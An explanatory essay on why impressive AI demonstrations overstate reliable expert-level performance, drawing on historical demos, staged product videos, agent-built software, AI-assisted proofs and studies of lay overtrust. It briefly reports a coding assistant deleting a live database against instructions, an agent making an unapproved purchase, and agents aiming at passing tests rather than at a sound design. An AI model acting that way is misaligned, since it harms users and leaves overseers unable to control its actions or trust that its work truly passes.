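# The gap between impressive AI demonstrations and reliable expert-level performance

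## What the gap is and the terms needed to describe it

In artificial intelligence (AI), the gap between demonstration and reliability is the difference between what a system can do at least once, under favourable conditions, and what it does dependably enough for people to give it an expert's work. The gap is easy to see in late 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations specialising in computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. In September Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had settled another of the field's most famous problems, on the equations of fluid flow, according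 to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Two days before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had also published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how much AI agents speed up its own research. When researchers delegate tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46% of them, a figure repeated in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). So OpenAI has a model that can solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but its agents fail at about half of the tasks of this length that its researchers give them.

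### Models, agents and benchmarks

The systems discussed here are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. To write an answer, the model estimates the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

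An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

A model may give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software picks one at random, choosing likelier candidates more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature zero, the software always picks the likeliest candidate, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

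In practice they often don't. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times at temperature zero and still saw results change. They attribute what variation remains to the way computers do arithmetic and the way companies run their servers. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can alter the last digits: in standard arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or to 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. That order can shift with the number of other requests on the server at that moment. When two candidate words are almost tied, a difference that small can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word it picked. An agent may then run a different search, read a different page and end up somewhere else entirely. (Models that reason at length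 before answering often give users no temperature setting. For those the researchers kept the defaults, so plain random drawing may explain part of the variation.)

### Capability, reliability and expert level

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refunds and bookings. In a demonstration, a manager plays a customer who needs to cancel a flight. The agent asks for the booking number, confirms the customer's identity, looks up the fare rules, cancels the seat and refunds the right amount. The people watching are impressed, with good reason. The airline then has the agent serve thousands of customers a day, who misspell their names, change their minds halfway through, ask for two things at once and sometimes try to persuade it to make exceptions to the rules.

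A demonstration is an example of a system succeeding, usually one that the presenter chose. It is evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. The manager watched the airline's agent process a refund, so the agent is capable of processing one. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, which they take from engineering practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making:

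- **Consistency** is getting the same outcome when the same task is run again under the same conditions. A customer whose refund the agent refuses on Monday should not get it by sending the same message on Tuesday.
- **Robustness** is keeping up performance when wording, tools, data or surroundings change. "Scrap my flight" should work as well as "cancel my booking", and the agent should cope when the booking database takes too long to respond.
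- **Predictability** is how well the system's stated confidence tells users when it will fail. If the agent marks a refund as doubtful, a member of staff can look at it before the money leaves.
- **Severity** concerns how much harm a failure does. A clumsy confirmation email and a refund to a stranger's card are both failures, and only one of them is likely to involve lawyers. The researchers call this part "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense.

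Reliability does not follow automatically from capability, and a system with very little capability can be very reliable. For example, a web form that only cancels one type of ticket may work every time.

Most benchmarks report one number, the share of tasks a system completed, often on a single run. This number doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. Suppose two agents that handle airline bookings both score 90%. The first handles every individual booking correctly and fails at all group bookings, which make up a tenth of the test. The second fails at random on a tenth of requests of every kind. An airline could use the first agent and send group bookings to its staff. It would have no such rule for the second agent. On a day with 5,000 requests, about 500 customers would get the wrong result, and nobody could know beforehand which ones.

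A benchmark that only counts successes also hides how serious each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues describe a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. Either failure would lower the score on such a benchmark by the same amount as a badly formatted answer.

Mistakes in the benchmark also affect the number. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that completes the task correctly and is confident it did so looks overconfident. For their airline tests, the researchers used τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent deals with simulated customers and changes records in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so they used only the other 26.

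How much reliability the airline needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that is right nine times in ten may save a lot of work if a clerk reads each refund before it goes out. Without that check, one refund in ten is wrong and the customer is the first to find the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults because programmers usually look at the code before using it.

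Expert level means performance that meets the standard of competent practitioners in the field, so the term is vague until someone specifies that standard. For the airline, it could be the error rate of an experienced clerk or the proportion of refunds that pass an audit at the end of the month. Clerks make mistakes too, so expert-level performance doesn't have to be perfect. An agent that scores 90% is better than clerks who score 80% on the same tasks, but far worse than clerks who score 99%. Clerks also know when to fetch a supervisor, which many benchmarks don't count toward the score. An agent can therefore have expert-level capability, meaning its best work matches a clerk's best work, but lack expert-level reliability.

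### Three earlier demonstrations

This problem predates language models. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. One result was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the system worked. Linguists at Georgetown University had given it six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents and a set of number codes. The rules compared the codes of neighbouring entries, then chose an equivalent or swapped the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* could become "angle" or "coal", depending on the ending that followed.

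The demonstration used more than sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. None was a question or contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Journalists preferred the twenty or so sentences on other subjects, and Hutchins concludes that the team had written dictionary entries and codes for those sentences specifically for the demonstration. The newspapers mentioned how small the experiment was, but they also printed a forecast from Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, that electronic translation in important areas might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three.

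The demonstration showed that a machine translation program could run, whereas all earlier work had been theoretical. But it gave no evidence about sentences outside the chosen patterns. When Georgetown began full-scale research in 1956, its researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

Ten years after that, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had set up to review the field, published its findings. Its chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation* (National Academies) concludes that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Part of the evidence was a test of readers, which came much closer to measuring usefulness than anything the audience saw in 1954. People who read Russian physics documents in raw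 machine translation were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after editors had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was still 13% lower than with a human translation. The committee then printed sentences from 1954 beside the output of four recent systems, noted that the old ones were more readable, and described such early results as "deceptively encouraging".

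Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the translations of the 1960s were poor but objects to comparing them with those of the 1954 system. The later translations were less readable because the systems were working on text that nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 system handled only sentences it had been built for. The committee's report brought substantial American funding to an end for some twenty years and persuaded much of the public that machine translation was hopeless. That belief was also wrong, since machine translation is now an everyday tool.

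The cross-country drive of 1995 was a more candid demonstration. That July, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University took a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego on a tour they called "No Hands Across America". A program named RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). It used video to find the centre of the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the project's own page, *No Hands Across America!*. They also steered when a newly paved road had no markings, or when the program could not cope with low sun or shadows.

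The trip showed that a computer could keep a car in its lane on many kinds of highway. It also produced data on the conditions in which RALPH failed, which was one of its two purposes. It did not test whether a computer could control speed, handle city traffic or drive with nobody on board. The two per cent of the distance that RALPH did not steer came to fifty miles, and an empty van would have had to drive all of them without help.

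Pomerleau and Jochem seem to have understood this well. They said at the time that fully autonomous driving was ten to twenty years away, and the company they founded sold a version of RALPH that warned human drivers when they drifted out of their lane. Even that forecast was somewhat too optimistic. In 2022, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* still listed driverless cars among the products that companies had demonstrated and publicised but never delivered. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

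In February 2011, IBM's Watson system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. This was far better evidence than the sentences of 1954, because Watson's builders had not seen the clues in advance. Watson also estimated its confidence in each possible answer and did not buzz when the estimate was too low. The final round of the first game, however, required every contestant to answer, and to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" Watson replied "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks.

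IBM then took Watson into cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for its doctors and shelved the project before using it on patients. The University of Texas auditors who reported the spending in 2016 examined contracts and payments but did not judge how well the system worked, so the episode alone proves little about Watson's medical ability. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported more direct evidence from internal IBM documents about a separate product, Watson for Oncology. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients. Unlike a quiz contestant, who answers clues with one short, known answer and can usually pass when unsure, an oncologist works from incomplete records, chooses between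 treatments on which specialists may disagree, and must still advise the patient.

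## What one successful demonstration proves

Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, and RALPH steered most of the way across America. A real success proves that a system can succeed, at least under the conditions of that day. But people who watch a demonstration usually want to know how often the system would succeed if they used it themselves, or whether it will soon handle harder tasks. A single success is weak evidence on both points, and how weak depends largely on how the presenter came to show it.

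### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an AI agent books a trip correctly 10% of the time, and its makers film 20 attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so they have about an 88% chance of getting at least one good recording to publish. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. The audience sees the same flawless booking it would see if the agent were right 99% of the time.

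Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from new evidence, shows how much the recording should change a viewer's mind. Consider a viewer who knows nothing about the agent's success rate, p, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The expected rate is 0.50. The viewer then watches one attempt that nobody selected, and it succeeds. Each value of p is then weighted in proportion to p, because better agents succeed more often, and the expected rate rises to 2/3, or about 0.67.

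If the viewer learns only that the agent succeeded at least once in 20 tries, each value of p gets the weight 1 − (1 − p)^20 instead. That weight is already 0.88 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.2, so a poor agent is almost as likely as an excellent one to succeed at least once. The expected success rate rises only from 0.50 to about 0.52. For at least one success in n tries, the expected rate is (n + 3) / (2(n + 2)), which falls towards 0.50 as n grows, and viewers seldom know n.

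The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the agent cannot book a trip at all. A viewer who seriously suspected that would learn a lot from even the most carefully selected success. Demonstrations of feats that people thought impossible therefore deserve attention, however many failed attempts came before them.

An AI system may be able to do many more tasks than it does reliably. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Anthropic could have filmed an impressive success on any of the 14, but a customer could not have counted on the same result for ten of them.

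### Staging, selection and hidden help

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about them in real time. The person made a few gestures, and a voice recognised the game of rock, paper, scissors. Google explained on its developer blog that its staff had actually given Gemini still photographs and typed prompts. For this game they had supplied pictures of all three hand shapes together, with a hint that it was a game. In the video's description, Google disclosed only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Unlike a real result selected from many attempts, the conversation in the video never took place. The evidence supported only the smaller claim that Gemini could name the game from three photographs and a hint.

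In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of the system working on a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown objected that Cognition had picked the job, that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for, and that it had spent time fixing errors in code it had written itself. In early 2025 three researchers at the company Answer.AI published the results of their own month-long trial of 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14 and gave inconclusive results on the other three. A system with a 15% success rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, so Cognition's video is compatible with Answer.AI's results.

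Human help can make a demonstration misleading even when everything shown is real. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and talked with guests. Bloomberg later reported that staff had controlled much of this remotely, and when a guest at the event asked, the voice from one robot said a human was assisting it. The event was decent evidence about the robots' hands and motors, but hardly any evidence about whether software could serve drinks and talk with guests on its own.

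Human help can make a demonstration hard to interpret even when it isn't secret. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had worked out but not published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempts. The company thought the model might have solved five of the problems. But the rules forbade human assistance, and according to the technology site The Stack, OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear transcripts, so nobody can now determine how much of the work was the model's.

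### A compiler and a browser

Two demonstrations from early 2026 were much more ambitious. In both, teams of agents wrote a large program with little or no human intervention, and the makers published the code, so outsiders could test it.

The first program was a compiler, which translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write one for the language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, for three families of processor. Carlini built the tests and the surrounding software that kept the agents on course, and for a large part of the work the agents could check their results against those of GCC, an established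 compiler.

Carlini, who works at Anthropic, openly described the compiler's limits. It relied on GCC for a small piece of code that Linux needs to start on some processors. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked before. The first bug report users filed on the public code was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simple program that beginners usually write first.

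According to the programmer Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and saw signs that the agents had aimed more at passing the tests than at a sound general design. This seems a fair verdict on an honest but narrow demonstration. It proved that agents could write a working compiler when the goal was precise and an excellent reference was available, but it gave little reason to trust that compiler with critical software such as a bank's.

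Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, was less careful with its web browser. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code, and chief executive Michael Truell announced that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). A programmer who writes at emsh.cat (2026) then tried to build it from the published code but could not find any saved version that compiled cleanly. Cursor's own automated builds were failing too.

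Willison did get the browser running within days. The Decoder reported that it displayed web pages recognisably, with visible glitches. Willison had predicted that nobody would build a browser mostly with AI before 2029, and conceded that he might have been "off by three years". Browser experts were more critical of the underlying design. Gregory Terzian, who works on the browser engine Servo, judged that it could never support a real browser engine.

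The critic at emsh.cat, who had caught Cursor overstating its evidence, was annoyed enough to try building a browser with one agent. In three days the agent wrote 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages without any third-party libraries, and Willison called the result "really impressive". The experiment confirmed Cursor's underlying claim that agents could write a basic browser. It also suggests that Cursor's million lines of code were a poor measure of the achievement.

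### The first-step fallacy

A compiler that can build Linux invites the thought that a replacement for GCC must be a few months away. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used the idea against AI research in general. The argument they attacked goes like this:

1. A system has done a small or simple version of a task.
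2. The full task requires only more of the same, such as more rules, more data or faster computers.
3. Therefore, if the work continues, the system will do the full task.

Dostert's 1954 forecast that translation would be an accomplished fact within five years has this form. The Georgetown demonstration established the first premise but did not test the second. Bar-Hillel illustrated what was wrong with the second premise with the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a child's toy box. A human translator knows that this pen is an enclosure, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that no bigger dictionary or longer list of grammar rules would give a computer that knowledge.

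Some early demonstrations did lead to full success, however. Dreyfus emphasized the weakness of early chess programs, one of which lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. A reviewer of his work in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a later program, MacHack, had beaten Dreyfus himself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had forecast in 1957 that this would take ten years. It took forty, but Deep Blue won largely by doing more of what the early programs did, which was to search through possible moves. Machine translation also succeeded, but only after researchers replaced hand-written rules with systems that learn from huge amounts of text. The second premise was therefore roughly right about chess and wrong about the translation methods of 1954, and nobody could have known this from the first demonstrations.

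Mathematics in 2026 shows the risk of using the fallacy to dismiss every demonstration. In May, OpenAI's model settled a question about distances between points posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. Exactly six months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes.

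Bar-Hillel argues that a first step alone is no reason to expect the last one. It is also no reason to think the last one is far away. A series of successes on increasingly hard problems, by systems that work in much the same way, is far better evidence than any single success, although it mostly supports forecasts about similar problems. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

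### When one success is enough

For some tasks, the success rate hardly matters. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for months. No doubt many of their ideas failed, but those failures do not affect whether the proof is correct. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

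Other people did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described the checks they had made. Experts had checked that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proved that statement and not an easier one, and several independent programs had checked and accepted the proof. Mathematicians can now use the theorem without running Claude again.

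The proof is weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone, since an expert guided the work throughout. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative about what a model can do alone, because most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried and made publishable progress on about 9%.

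Those numbers are remarkable for research mathematics. Human experts had failed at every one of these problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The roughly 3,600 other attempts used only computing time. But if an airline's refund agent handled 4,000 requests with the same 9% success rate, more than 3,600 customers would have the wrong refund, and the airline could not discard those cases. Customers judge the agent on their own case, so a suitable measure would be closer to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

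A low success rate is tolerable in mathematics if someone can discard the bad outputs before anybody relies on them. The same is true of a search for weaknesses in an encryption scheme, where one working attack is enough. Having a clerk check the refund agent's output would not make the agent useful, because with a 9% success rate the clerk would be doing nearly all the work.

The result is then only as reliable as the check, and "checked in Lean" does not always mean that the main theorem was checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, looks at 290 of OpenAI's October results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is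 only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Three other papers, which had no Lean code, turned out to contain a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

The number of failures is useful even when the successful proofs have been checked perfectly. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August, Willison noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. A mathematician can build on one of the ten theorems without that number, but needs it when deciding whether to give the model another problem. In September, a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), asking companies to disclose how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones their models failed to solve. OpenAI's October release included statistics on attempted problems, which showed a success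 rate far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues attribute to an earlier announcement by the company.

Some tasks need to succeed only once but produce something that has to work every time. Carlini's agents had to write one working compiler, and he could discard every version that failed its tests. But people run a compiler again and again, on programs its developers have never seen, and a single wrong instruction can corrupt a program without warning.

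## Why lay observers overestimate what they are shown

The compiler that Carlini's agents wrote could build Linux, yet the first bug users reported was that it did not compile "Hello world". If a human programmer had written it, few people would have thought to test "Hello world". People who can do something difficult can usually do easier things of the same kind, mostly because they learned the easy things first. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Watching a person succeed at a hard task is therefore good evidence of how well they would do many tasks nobody has watched them do. Lay observers make the same inference about AI systems, whose skills can be much more uneven.

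*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes the inference with a simple model in which the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants solve 60% of hard problems and 98% of easy ones, while weak applicants solve 5% and 70%. Before any test, an employer should expect an applicant to solve an easy problem 84% of the time. If the applicant then solves a hard problem, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the applicant is strong from 50% to 92%, and the expected success rate on easy problems rises to 96%. If the applicant instead fails an easy problem, the expected success rate on hard ones drops from about 33% to 8%.

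Now suppose the applicant is an AI system that solves 60% of hard problems and 80% of easy ones. After seeing it solve one hard problem, the employer expects it to solve 96% of easy problems, well above the actual 80%. After seeing it fail one easy problem, the employer expects it to solve 8% of hard problems, far below the actual 60%.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the overestimate as confusing performance with competence. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the wider ability people would assume in a human who performed it. In a 2017 essay, Brooks considered software that could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who gave that label would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people throw one and whether anyone can eat it. The software of the time knew none of this. Current language models can answer questions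 about all three, but their gaps are less obvious, so a user is less likely to find one in a short trial.

An early form of this mistake is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its language sounds human. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and rearranging the sentence according to fixed patterns. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program replied "Your boyfriend made you come here", though it had no information about boyfriends. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions that he later opposed the use of such systems in "interpersonal"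 settings. Unlike ELIZA, which could do almost nothing beyond producing such sentences, today's models have many abilities, and users have to work out which ones.

### Generalising from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answer to another. They asked each participant how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from mathematics to law.

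For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change what they expected on an arithmetic question. When they did change their estimates, the changes were regular enough for a small language model trained on their judgments to predict fairly well.

The researchers then used that small model to simulate a user of eight AI systems. The user has a belief b, between 0 and 1, that an answer will be correct. The score is b if the answer is correct and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, and the researchers rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α represents how much the user minds errors, and the user relies on the system only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a user with a 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. For a cautious user with a 99% threshold, it scored lowest,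 at 0.379, below the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392.

GPT-4's last place means little by itself, because the margin is tiny and the estimates use only 500 sampled pairs. The low scores of all eight systems matter more. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a system got wrong, and a score of 0.38 means the user had given those answers about a 62% chance of being right. The strongest system's mistakes were no easier to predict than the weakest system's.

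A more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic. When they see the second model solve multivariable calculus, they give it single-variable problems too, and get wrong answers.

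Dreyfuss and Raux tested their account with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants lowered their prediction for a person by about 6.5 points and for ChatGPT by about 3.2. They seem to have realised that ChatGPT was different, but they still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder.

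Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw the result of each one. Humans were right on 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% did. These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

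### Mistakes on easy tasks

This would matter less if AI systems never failed at tasks that people find easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which models never fail. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule, and ranked each item by how difficult people expected it to be.

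Models made more errors as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were a useful guide on average. But with few exceptions, models made errors even at the easiest levels. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Models that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3913 and 92. When early models could not do a task, they often produced nothing usable, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer.

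Zhou and colleagues then asked people to mark the models' answers as right or wrong. Participants accepted many wrong answers, even on easy items, except on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which anyone can check quickly. Most participants were not experts. The models predate those that reason at length before answering, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

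Its closest successor, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 current models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, even though the researchers had written the tasks to make models fail. Mistakes on simple tasks have clearly become rarer.

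AI models still struggle with different tasks than people do. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds that people found easier. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, so the correlation may well be weaker, or even positive, for everyday tasks. Many of the errors would be easy to miss, because in 40% of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. People are also unlikely to check a model's answer when they trust it with the task, such as counting mugs.

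Within one kind of task, how hard people find a problem can still be a good guide to how hard models will find it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with models on 160 reasoning problems and finds a correlation of 0.67. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters solved. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human difficulty and model difficulty diverge as models become better at reasoning. A user who has watched a model solve ten logic puzzles has probably learned something about how it will do on the eleventh, but very little about how it will do on a different kind of task.

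### Fluent answers and long explanations

Users can also judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people to see how well this works. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, the answers came with the model's ordinary explanations.

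The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models held useful information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers would naturally be overconfident. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

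A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Length is a reasonable clue to whether a person knows the subject, since somebody who knows no physics will struggle to write 115 coherent words about colliding carts, but a language model can write that much for almost any answer, right or wrong.

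Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants overruled the model in 18% of cases. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%.

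### Lay and expert judges

Lay people can accept AI answers that experts rate as inaccurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, already an old model, answer 150 questions that users had posted on a telemedicine site. Based on ratings from four physicians, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Then 96 lay people judged a mixture of AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing which was which. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. The last two figures do not differ significantly, and participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' advice.

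However, the physicians who classed the answers knew that a machine had written them. Three of them also rated the doctors' replies, and they scored the AI significantly lower than the doctors. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect prejudice against AI. The threshold was also strict, since an answer counted as low accuracy if one physician called it accurate and three called it "maybe" accurate. Lay people trusted answers that physicians doubted, but they might not have been better off with the doctors' replies.

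Lay people have a similar preference in law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found in two experiments that people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. In one case, a neighbour seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer wrote that such work "can lead to enforcement action". The model called the work illegal and cited a rule about conservation areas, although the question did not mention a conservation area. Firm advice is easier to act on, whether or not it applies. In a third experiment, participants could tell the two sources apart better than chance, so people were not simply mistaking the model for a lawyer.

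Lay readers and experts disagreed about AI-written fiction in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compares AI passages with passages by expert human writers. The judges were 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the quality of the human writing by roughly eight to one. General readers chose the AI passage in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

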